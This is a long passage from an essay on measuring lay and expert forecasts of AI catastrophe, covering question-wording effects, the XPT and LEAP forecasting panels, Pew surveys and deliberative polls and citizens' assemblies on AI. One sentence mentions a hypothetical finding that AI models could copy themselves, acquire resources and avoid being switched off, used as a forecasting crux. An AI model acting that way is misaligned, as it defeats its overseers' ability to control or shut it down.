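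Asking about an unlikely event can also make it seem more likely. Morris notes that people mostly treat tiny probabilities as zero until someone makes them think about one, and then they give it too much weight. The experiments in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* suggest one reason. Mock jurors gave more weight to the possibility that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people who would match. Most people can easily picture machines destroying humanity because they have seen it in films, and this could raise their answers in either format.

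### Whether experts are immune

The institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters by September 2024, when Rodriguez and Harris published their interview. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them because the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction, 0.38%, shows that they were comfortable giving probabilities below 1%. But another commenter replied that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still matter a great deal. A thousandfold drop would bring the superforecasters' figure to about 1 in 260,000.

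The best evidence on experts comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers who had published at six leading venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who report the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, deliberately gave different wordings to different people. The survey predates most of the AI systems now in use, so its results are better evidence of how wording affects answers than of what researchers believe today.

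The wording of the question changed the forecast dates a lot. The surveyors asked some researchers how likely it was that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task within 10, 20 or 50 years. They asked others how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% or 90%. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17. The forecast also depended on whether the surveyors asked about tasks or occupations. Researchers gave a 50% chance of machines beating humans at all tasks by 2047 and at all occupations by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues couldn't fully explain the gap, but noted that the occupation question came after a series of questions about particular jobs, which may have changed how people thought about it.

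On extinction, everyone answered a general question and then one of three direct ones:

| What the researchers estimated | Median | Gave at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The long-run impact of machines that outperform humans at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", as one of five outcomes adding to 100% | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
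| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Humans' inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 10% | 51% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The last result seems to contradict this, but different researchers answered the two questions, and the shares who said 10% or more were 47% and 51%, a difference that could well be chance. This small difference doubled the median because researchers like round numbers. When slightly fewer than half of them say 10% or more, the median drops to the next popular answer, 5%.

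The first two rows of the table show a larger inconsistency. The general question should have drawn higher answers than the direct one, because it assumed that the machines would exist and because "extremely bad" is broader than extinction or disempowerment. Yet its mean was 9%, while *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives 16.2% for the direct question. The general question required people to divide 100% among five outcomes, which probably reminded them how many other things could happen. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for the version with a 100-year deadline, so the deadline made little difference by comparison.

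So question wording affects AI researchers too, but the largest of these effects was a factor of nearly four (24 years away when asked about tasks, 93 when asked about occupations), and on extinction the wording changed their answers by about a factor of two. This is only partly reassuring, because every version of the extinction question used percentages, so the survey didn't test how researchers would answer in the form "1 in X" after reading about lightning.

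Who answers can matter more than the wording. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a later group of forecasters, roughly junior AI professionals, three-quarters of whom gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than a 10% chance. At a public event at Harvard, organisers adapted the direct question from 2023, adding the word "unimpeded" and offering ranges to choose from. Before the event, the audience's median answer was 40–60%. The people who attend such an event are unusual, so the ranges don't fully explain this result, but someone with no idea would also naturally choose a range centred on 50%.

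More recent surveys of AI researchers don't always ask for probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

Even professional forecasting researchers can mislabel what they have measured. In its LEAP survey, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report first presented as a probability. The institute changed the wording after a reader objected, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. The two measures differ because an expert who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid.

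### What a sound elicitation would include

The question should name one event and a deadline. Extinction and permanent disempowerment need separate questions, because a person may think the second is much more likely. The researchers should randomly assign people to answer in percentages or as "1 in X", with or without reference events, and publish the results of all four versions. If the answers still differ by a factor of thousands, readers should know that before anyone uses one of them in a cost-benefit calculation.

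Reference events can help people as well as mislead them. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. He told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and she moved to 1 in 70,000, close to the true answer of around 1 in 50,000. The example improved her estimate because she could reason about whether stings kill more people than lightning does. AI is harder to compare with lightning because the two are so different. The list of reference events should therefore cover the whole range of probabilities evenly, and different respondents should see different lists, so that researchers can measure how much the examples change people's answers.

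Practice questions about rare events with known frequencies would show which people and which formats to trust. The institute has been working on this, and Karger described an experiment led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov in which some formats produced more accurate forecasts of low-probability events than others. He warned that they had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people and that the result might not hold up. Morris also mentions plans to test top forecasters in simulated worlds, where the researchers know the true probabilities.

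Goldstein and Rothschild, in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, controlled what information each person saw, so that every question had a right answer. They found that lay intuitions about probability can be highly accurate, but that the accuracy depends strongly on how the question is asked. Answers were more accurate when the researchers computed the statistics from a whole distribution that each person built on a screen than when they asked for the statistics directly. However, their subjects had seen the relevant information, and no comparable sample exists for AI catastrophes.

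The answer scale needs room for very small probabilities. *The Improbability Scale* uses the negative base-10 logarithm of the probability, so each extra point means a chance ten times smaller, and one in a thousand and one in a million get as much space as one in ten. On this scale, 2% is 1.7 and 1 in 30 million is about 7.5. The midpoint of a 0 to 10 version is 1 in 100,000, so an unsure person who drifts towards the centre will end up near that figure, much as she would drift towards 50% on an ordinary scale. Some of these people would choose a separate "no idea" option if they had one.

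*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a scale with words next to the numbers, which medical specialists used to estimate probabilities for a model of oesophageal cancer. Stan Pinsent, commenting on Morris's post, suggested asking first for a rough range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrowing it down. He also proposed showing people what their answers imply and letting them revise. A respondent who answers 2% could be shown that this means 20 chances in 1,000 and makes extinction by AI 6,000 times as likely as dying from lightning. If she still says 2%, the number is much more likely to reflect what she believes.

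The survey should also ask respondents separately how concerned they are and what they want governments to do, so that they are less tempted to express their worry through the probability they give. Experts and superforecasters should go through the same procedure. Otherwise, a gap between their forecasts and the public's could come from differences in how well each group handles small numbers.

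## What happens when lay people deliberate about AI

People answering even a well-designed probability question may never have thought about an AI catastrophe before. Their answers show what the public thinks with little information and a few minutes to consider the question. In the late 1980s James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, began developing a way to find out what people would think if they had more information and time. He ran the first "deliberative poll" in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026).

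Deliberation could help show where lay people's fear of AI comes from. If it comes mostly from films and headlines, it should shrink when people have time to question experts who disagree. Any fear that remained afterwards would be harder to attribute to ignorance.

### How a deliberative poll works

The organisers recruit a random sample of the population and survey it. They then send participants a briefing document with background on the issue and the arguments for and against each proposal. Many people won't finish a long document, so Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford opens the document with summaries and plays a video version of about five minutes before each session, according to its *California Considers*.

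Next, the participants discuss the issue in small moderated groups. Each group chooses the questions it most wants answered, and experts with competing views answer them in front of all the participants. The participants then take the survey again. They don't have to reach agreement, because the survey measures how their individual answers change.

A separate control group takes both surveys without deliberating. Suppose support for a law rises from 40% to 55% among the participants and from 41% to 46% in the control group. News or advertising may have moved everyone by five points, so the organisers can credit deliberation with the other ten:

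(55 − 40) − (46 − 41) = 10

Comparing participants with a control group works best if the organisers choose at random who deliberates. If the control group consists of people who turned the invitation down, they may care less about the issue than the participants do and react differently to the same news.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that when people who lean the same way discuss an issue together, they tend to move further in that direction, partly because they hear more arguments for their own side and partly because they want to fit in. Fishkin and his colleagues reply that a deliberative poll removes the conditions that produce this effect. Random sampling mixes people with different views, and the briefing and the experts supply arguments that a one-sided group would miss. Participants also give their final answers privately, so they gain little by going along with the group.

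At the end of a Stanford poll in June 2023, 91% of participants believed that anyone who wants to vote should be allowed to, according to NORC's *Deliberative Poll on Democratic Reform* (2023). This broad agreement suggests that Democrats and Republicans did not push each other to extremes, though many participants may have agreed before they arrived.

On AI, however, even a random sample leans one way from the start. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. A group of ten drawn at random from that population has a 73% chance of including at least six people who hold this view. Most small groups would therefore start with a majority in favour of a slower pace, and Sunstein's effect could push them further even if every group had a good mix of Democrats and Republicans. To check for this, the organisers could compare groups that started with a worried majority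 to groups that didn't.

### Stanford's two deliberations of 2025

In October 2025, for *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act. The control groups had 273 and 67 people respectively. The act covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, but not generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Participants discussed the use of these algorithms in workplaces, healthcare and housing, the rights of consumers, and the legal responsibilities of the companies that develop or deploy them. The poll therefore didn't measure fear of a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

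The design also makes small changes hard to detect. When opinion is fairly evenly divided, a gap of up to nine points between 202 participants and 273 controls could easily be chance. For the Colorado groups, the figure is about eighteen points. The researchers can also use the first survey to measure how much each person changed. If answers are about as steady as in the Annenberg survey, where the correlation between the two waves was 0.64, this lowers the figures to roughly eight and fifteen points.

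Those figures are still optimistic, because people in the same small group hear the same arguments and tend to shift their views in the same direction. If the correlation between members of a group of ten is even 0.05, 202 people provide only as much information as about 140 who had never met.

But samples are small mainly because larger ones cost more. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and a leading advocate of citizens' assemblies, points to a forum that Meta ran with Stanford in 2022. Nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries deliberated in small online groups about harassment in virtual reality. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes a far larger plan that Fishkin once proposed with Bruce Ackerman, a "Deliberation Day" on which the whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before an election.

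The lab's second deliberation on AI in 2025 took place in November, with 503 people from the United States and India. They discussed how companies should develop and deploy AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part as industry partners. Academics and nonprofit organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, and some also served on the expert panels.

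In *People Shaping AI*, the lab announced that participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. During the discussions, they became open to riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the agent to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing. The announcement gives no percentages for the two surveys, so readers can't tell how much participants' views on riskier uses shifted.

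A common objection to deliberative polls is that whoever writes the briefing controls the outcome. Having outside organisations check the briefing is a reasonable defence against false or slanted claims, but a weaker one against a narrow question. The six companies have a commercial interest in agents, and the forum asked how to deploy them, which assumes that someone will. A participant who concluded that nobody should build more capable agents could have said so only in answers to questions about something else.

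Fishkin's defenders can reply that participants choose their own questions for the experts, so they can raise what the briefing left out. But they choose those questions after reading the briefing, and someone new to the subject may not know what is missing. Researchers could measure the briefing's effect by having two teams with different outlooks write separate versions, giving each version to a random half of the sample, and comparing the two halves' views after deliberation.

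### How a citizens' assembly differs

Citizens' assemblies also begin with a random draw, expert presentations and discussion. They are usually smaller and last longer than deliberative polls, and their members write recommendations together. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) treats both as kinds of "deliberative mini-public", a random sample that considers a policy question on behalf of the wider population. It cites the Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion and the French convention on climate change as prominent examples.

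The assembly produces a text, whereas a deliberative poll produces two sets of percentages. A text can include conditions and reasons that no pollster thought to offer. But it may not show how many members had doubts, and it doesn't show whether opinions changed unless the organisers also run surveys.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how organisers at EPFL, a Swiss university, chose the members of an assembly by lot. They wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 filled in a questionnaire about AI and 177 said they were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers then drew 40 members from the 177, adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views.

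The adjustment reduced the share of people with a university-level education from 49% of the volunteers to 38% of the final group, so each of them had in effect about 60% of the other volunteers' chance of being selected. But the organisers could adjust only for traits they had asked about. Of the people who got a letter, 2.5% volunteered, and someone who gives up two weekends to talk about AI probably cares more about it, or enjoys meetings more, than a neighbour of the same age and education.

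The 40 members met in November 2025. On the first day Marcel Salathé, co-director of the AI Center, explained the history of AI, how it works and what resources it needs, and two members of parliament discussed regulation and digital sovereignty. On the second day the members heard from more experts, then sorted their concerns into eight clusters. They cut these to five on the third day and wrote proposals on the fourth, voting where they disagreed and editing the text together on a large screen.

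The members ended with 20 proposals on the role of the state, access and education, work, labels for human-made content, and responsible use. For example, they wanted a federal office for AI and a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. None of the proposals was about catastrophe, but in their preamble, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", the members called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions autonomously.

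The assembly gave one of its five themes to work and none to losing control of AI, which is surprising given the answers to the questionnaire. Among the 734 respondents, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI systems may become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were as concerned about job losses. According to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, 40% chose preventing uncontrolled AI as one of their top two policy priorities.

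The members may have discussed the subject and decided that it mattered less than they had thought, but it is at least as likely that the process led them to other topics. They had to write proposals for Swiss society and politicians, who can do more about retraining than about AI laboratories in California. According to the organisers, the presentations concentrated on how AI works, who governs it and how Switzerland should respond. The 20 proposals are therefore not good evidence that informed citizens stop worrying about catastrophe.

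The host may also have influenced the assembly. The members met at EPFL, and their main speaker worked there. They proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL among the recipients, along with Apertus, a language model that EPFL helped to build. But respondents to the earlier questionnaire already trusted universities most to develop AI responsibly (57%, compared with 10% for technology companies), so the members might have made the same request if they had met elsewhere.

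In an exit survey, 39 members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. This shows that they didn't feel pushed, but people seldom notice what a presentation omits. On average, they also reported a more favourable view of AI than before. The change was statistically significant, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but it may not have been large. Without a control group, the organisers can't separate the effect of deliberating from other effects, such as that of spending two enjoyable weekends with other people.

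### The missing deliberation on catastrophe

No organiser appears to have asked a random sample of people to deliberate about the risk of an AI catastrophe, with a balanced briefing, opposing experts, and surveys before and after. The exercises so far have dealt with more immediate uses of AI. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on one about chatbots. Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law says it involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

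Some public deliberations on AI have titles that make them sound closer to catastrophic risk than they were. In October 2023, Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University helped to convene the Public Assembly on High Risk AI, which Brookings calls the first national deliberative event on AI in the United States. Forty randomly selected residents met online over eight days. But GWU DataGovHub's *Public Opinion on AI* reports that the "high risk" systems they considered were used in administration, health, web search and face recognition. In Snohomish County, Washington, another 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

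The deliberation closest to this subject was run by Project Save the World, a campaigning organisation that invited its own members rather than choosing participants by lot. They held five weeks of private conversations beginning in October 2025, according to Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and discussed whether developers know enough to keep AI under human control. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) records that they would ideally have paused AI development until its basic design was safer, but thought a pause unrealistic. They disagreed over whether companies should publish the internal parameters of their models, with some persuaded by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about misuse. Their conclusions are thoughtful, but they may not represent the views of lay people who hadn't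 already joined a campaigning group.

There are proposals for something more representative. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) call for a citizens' assembly, drawn from across humanity and independent of AI companies and national governments, to address the pace of development. In her other essay, Landemore suggests starting with a global consultation through existing chatbots, because it could produce a draft within months, and holding slower assemblies later. She would ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. The answers could be valuable, but they wouldn't show how likely people thought a catastrophe was.

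An exercise on catastrophe would have to measure that separately from how much risk participants were willing to accept. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that assemblies are good at judging values and acceptable risk but poorly placed to make technical diagnoses. If this is right, deliberation is better suited to the question of how much risk to accept.

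The organisers would also have to decide what a balanced briefing means when experts disagree this much. Deliberative polls usually let both sides argue their case. If one speaker puts the risk at 90% and another at nearly zero, a listener who can't judge between them may well settle on 50%, far above the median expert's forecast. Dividing the time according to how many experts hold each view would avoid this but leave little time for a minority that might be right. A sensible compromise is to let both speakers argue and also show participants the full range of expert forecasts, including how many experts are near each end.

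### What the Harvard book event measured

The audience at the Harvard event did give probabilities both before and after hearing arguments about extinction. At the event, in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

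In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Soares and Kestin report that 89 of roughly 180 audience members answered both surveys. These respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to 70%.

The rise in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. The middle answer ranges were 20 points wide, so the median rose 20 points by moving up just one range. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times.

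The people who changed their answers were mostly those who knew least about the subject by their own account:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

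People already familiar with the arguments for extinction risk did not start out with higher estimates than newcomers, as we would expect if hearing those arguments persuaded people permanently. This counts against reading the table as newcomers learning what the others already knew. Newcomers may simply be easier to persuade. The fall among experts reflects two people out of ten, too few to support any conclusion.

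Soares and Kestin calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if upward changes really were more common than downward ones than if both were equally likely. The figure comes from the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 of whom went up and 6 down:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,700

This rules out people changing their answers at random. It doesn't show whether they moved because of good arguments, a persuasive speaker or a feeling that the higher answer was expected, since all three would make upward changes more common.

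Self-selection mainly affects the level of the estimates. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in the 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. So the 70% median can't be taken as what an informed public would think. Self-selection may also distort the change, because people who thought the title absurd stayed at home, and no one knows whether the talk would have persuaded or annoyed them.

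Forty attendees answered only the first survey. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the matched group overstates the effect. If none of those 40 had changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey would have been a little over four points.

The choice of speaker is a bigger problem. In a deliberative poll, an expert who thought the risk small would have had as much time as Soares and could have answered him directly. Kestin raised objections, but Soares got to reply to each one. The audience became both more worried and more confident, which the two authors take as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. An hour spent mostly with one side's best advocate would explain the change just as well.

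A control group that answered the questions twice without hearing the talk would have shown whether repetition alone changes the answers. But little else was likely to change them in an hour, so the researchers would probably have learned more from a second audience randomly assigned to hear an equally skilled sceptic. If that audience had lowered its estimates by six points, the result would measure how persuasive speakers are.

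The Swiss assembly and the Harvard audience allow a very rough version of that comparison. The assembly's members heard mainly from the co-director of an AI research centre and came away with a more favourable view of AI. The Harvard audience heard from a man who thinks AI will kill everyone and came away more afraid. The two events differed in many other ways, so the match between speakers and opinions may be a coincidence. Still, anyone planning to use a deliberating group as a guide to informed opinion should find out who spoke to the group.

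### Whether the effects last

Critics also doubt that opinions formed in a weekend last after participants go home. Stanford's best answer is America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought together more than 500 randomly selected American voters to discuss five major national issues. The researchers surveyed the participants and a control group again about a year later. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects*, Siu, Bradburn and colleagues found significant differences between the two groups in how people intended to vote and how they actually voted. They attribute this to a lasting increase in political engagement.

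This is fairly strong evidence that deliberation can still have some effect a year later, but weaker evidence that particular opinions last. A person can stay interested in politics, and vote differently as a result, while forgetting most of what changed her mind about any one issue. An estimate of the probability of extinction seems especially likely to fade, since nothing in daily life would remind her how she arrived at it.

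Whether fading matters depends on its cause. If participants drift back because they have forgotten the facts, their answers at the end of the deliberation are still the best guide to what they think when informed. Similarly, a juror who can't explain the forensic evidence a year after the trial may still have reached a sound verdict when she understood it. If participants remember the facts and drift back anyway, the original change may have come from the mood in the room. Researchers could tell these cases apart by repeating some factual questions in the later survey.

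### Better reasons and better forecasts

Nenad Stojanović, a professor at the University of Geneva who helped run the Swiss assembly, describes an assembly as a way to turn intuitive opinion into reflective judgment. The results partly support him on trade-offs. A poll on whether AI agents should handle medical decisions gets a yes or a no, whereas participants in the Stanford forum worked out which safeguards would change their answer. Members of the AI Risk Inquiry distinguished the pause they wanted from what they thought could happen. Members of the Swiss assembly had to argue for their choice of five themes before they could start on proposals.

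A decision-maker can use this kind of answer directly because "don't let it act without approval" is already nearly a rule, while "slow down" is hard to turn into one. A deliberating group can also show whether people still object to a risk after accepting the experts' estimate of it, as the neighbour with the barn did. Ordinary polls rarely show this because they don't give people the estimate first.

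These exercises offer no evidence that deliberation makes forecasts more accurate. They mostly asked about policy, and the forecasts from the Harvard event can't be scored. Evidence from skilled forecasters doesn't settle the question either. Experts and superforecasters in the XPT still disagreed about AI after months of debate, but people can become more accurate without agreeing.

Deliberation could improve lay judgments about AI in some ways and worsen them in others. Someone who thinks that AI systems can't yet write working software will make poor forecasts about AI, and an afternoon with an expert would correct that belief. But a discussion can also spread one confident person's mistake to the whole group. When people guess separately, many of their errors cancel out in the average because some guess too high and others too low, but errors they have talked each other into don't cancel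 because they all point in the same direction.

The next deliberative poll on AI could test this at little extra cost. The organisers could add about twenty questions with answers due within a year, such as whether a given law will pass or how a new model will score on a published test. They would ask both the participants and the control group for probabilities before and after the deliberation. A year later they could compare Brier scores and check whether the people who changed their forecasts most had become more accurate or only more confident.

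## Where lay and expert forecasts agree and where they part

When the Forecasting Research Institute asked in 2022 how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, lay people and AI experts gave similar answers, while superforecasters gave much lower ones. The median was 2% among college graduates in the public survey, compared with 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The graduates and experts may have agreed only because of the answer format, since the graduates' answers were vastly lower when they later gave them as "1 in X".

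The tournament also asked about an AI catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity. The AI experts' median estimate was 12% and the superforecasters' was about 2%. Both groups thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe, mainly because killing everyone would be hard. Several teams argued that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down people living on remote islands or in deep forest.

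Experts and superforecasters differed proportionally more about extinction than about catastrophe. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute reported medians of 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters, a factor of about two. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% and 1%, a factor of six.

### What months of argument changed

Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion barely narrowed these gaps. They also found that the participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated the long-run risk that other people would forecast.

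A survey after the tournament offers a rough test of why superforecasters were less worried than AI experts, and it suggests they disagreed mostly about what powerful AI would do, more than whether AI would become powerful. Respondents estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070. The median among superforecasters who answered was 0.225% without that assumption and 1% with it, while the AI experts' median went from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore still six times as high as the superforecasters', compared with nine times without the assumption.

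The institute then tried again for longer with 22 people who disagreed sharply. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the "concerned" participants, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Karger said in the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Harris published that the groups had begun at about 25% and 0.1%, so they can't have moved much.

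By his account, participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments well. They also looked for events in the next few years that would bring them closer together. One was an independent evaluator concluding that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. Participants expected even the best of these short-term questions to close only about one point of the 25-point gap.

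Yet the two sides agreed on a good deal. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. The concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next 1,000 years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Such outcomes included extinction, and the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. Much of the two groups' disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous.

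Some of the lay people who called the risk significant in polls that set no deadline, such as Public First's, may therefore disagree with the superforecasters less than the percentages suggest.

When the XPT's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both the experts and the superforecasters gave AI the largest share. A funder deciding only where to put the next dollar would not have needed to know which group was right about the probability of catastrophe.

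### Smaller disasters

More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same question to experts, superforecasters and members of the public in the ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked for the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

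The damage threshold is high, at almost five times the cybercrime losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. The death threshold is much lower, and a single airliner crash caused by AI could meet it. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. They mentioned military systems next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

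Experts and superforecasters also thought that if such an event occurred, it had an even chance of happening by 2035. For the experts, that implies a chance of roughly 31% by 2035 (0.62 × 0.5). Their estimate for the next nine years is therefore almost as high as the public's for the next twenty-four.

The experts gave far lower probabilities for a catastrophe:

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
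| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI in the slow scenario and about two-thirds in the rapid one.

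Some forecasters expected a deadly accident but gave a catastrophe only a few percent chance. They thought that smaller disasters would serve as warnings, and that governments would impose protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Others doubted this. The disagreement matters for policy because anyone who relies on warnings is assuming that the first serious accident will be small enough to learn from.

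The institute's highlights give catastrophe medians only for experts, but the public's answers about smaller disasters limit how high its median for a catastrophe could be. Any AI catastrophe would also count as an event that kills at least 50 people, so a consistent person can't think the catastrophe more likely. At least half of LEAP's public group gave the smaller event a chance of 35% or less, so if they were consistent, they also gave a catastrophe by 2050 no more than 35%. A minority could still have been very frightened, since the median for the smaller event could have been 35% even if 17% of the group had been almost certain of a catastrophe.

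### Benefits

LEAP's public group also expected less good from AI. In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel said how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years and how it would change several human abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these results:

| Share who expected AI to... | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
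| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Have a positive effect on the US | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| Make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The superforecasters were the most hopeful about the country and also the most likely to expect a serious accident. They expected AI to have large effects that were mostly good but included some disasters.

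The public expected AI to have less impact by 2040 than experts and superforecasters did. The panel rated that impact on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to compare technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at level 8 and agriculture is at level 9. Among people who answered both the first and eighth waves, the average ratings in the eighth were 8.06 for experts, 7.89 for superforecasters and 7.25 for the public. Over the nine months between those waves, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and the public's by only 0.07, which doubled the gap between them. The public also expected AI to master longer software tasks several years later than the other groups did.

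The Forecasting Research Institute devoted its tenth wave, in June and July 2026, to the benefits of AI (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, down from about 2.5 million in 2023. US life expectancy, now 79, would reach 85 by 2100 in the slow scenario and 95 in the rapid one. Rapid progress would also raise annual economic growth in rich countries to 5% by 2050, from about 2% over the past two decades.

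The public and the experts both expected faster AI progress to reduce deaths from these diseases, but the public expected a smaller reduction.

Most groups expected the world's average life satisfaction to rise only slightly by 2040, whether AI progress was slow or rapid. Their median forecasts were about 5.5 to 5.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with an actual average of 5.44 in 2025. Some forecasters pointed out that the average had barely moved through a financial crisis and a pandemic. Others thought that the new wealth would not be widely shared, or that people would lose their sense of purpose.

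### The public and AI experts in Pew's surveys

LEAP's public group is small and unusually engaged. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a larger and more typical public sample. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October that year. It found the experts among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Pew asked about attitudes and expectations, not numerical probabilities, and the surveys are now more than two years old.

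| | AI experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Expect fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
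| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Of the experts, 56% expected AI's overall impact to be positive, compared with 17% of the public. The make-up of the expert sample explains only a little of this gap. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect, so about three-quarters of the sample must have been men. If half had been women, the expert total would have been about 50%, still almost three times the public's. Women among the experts were also three times as likely to expect a positive effect as women in the general public, at 12%.

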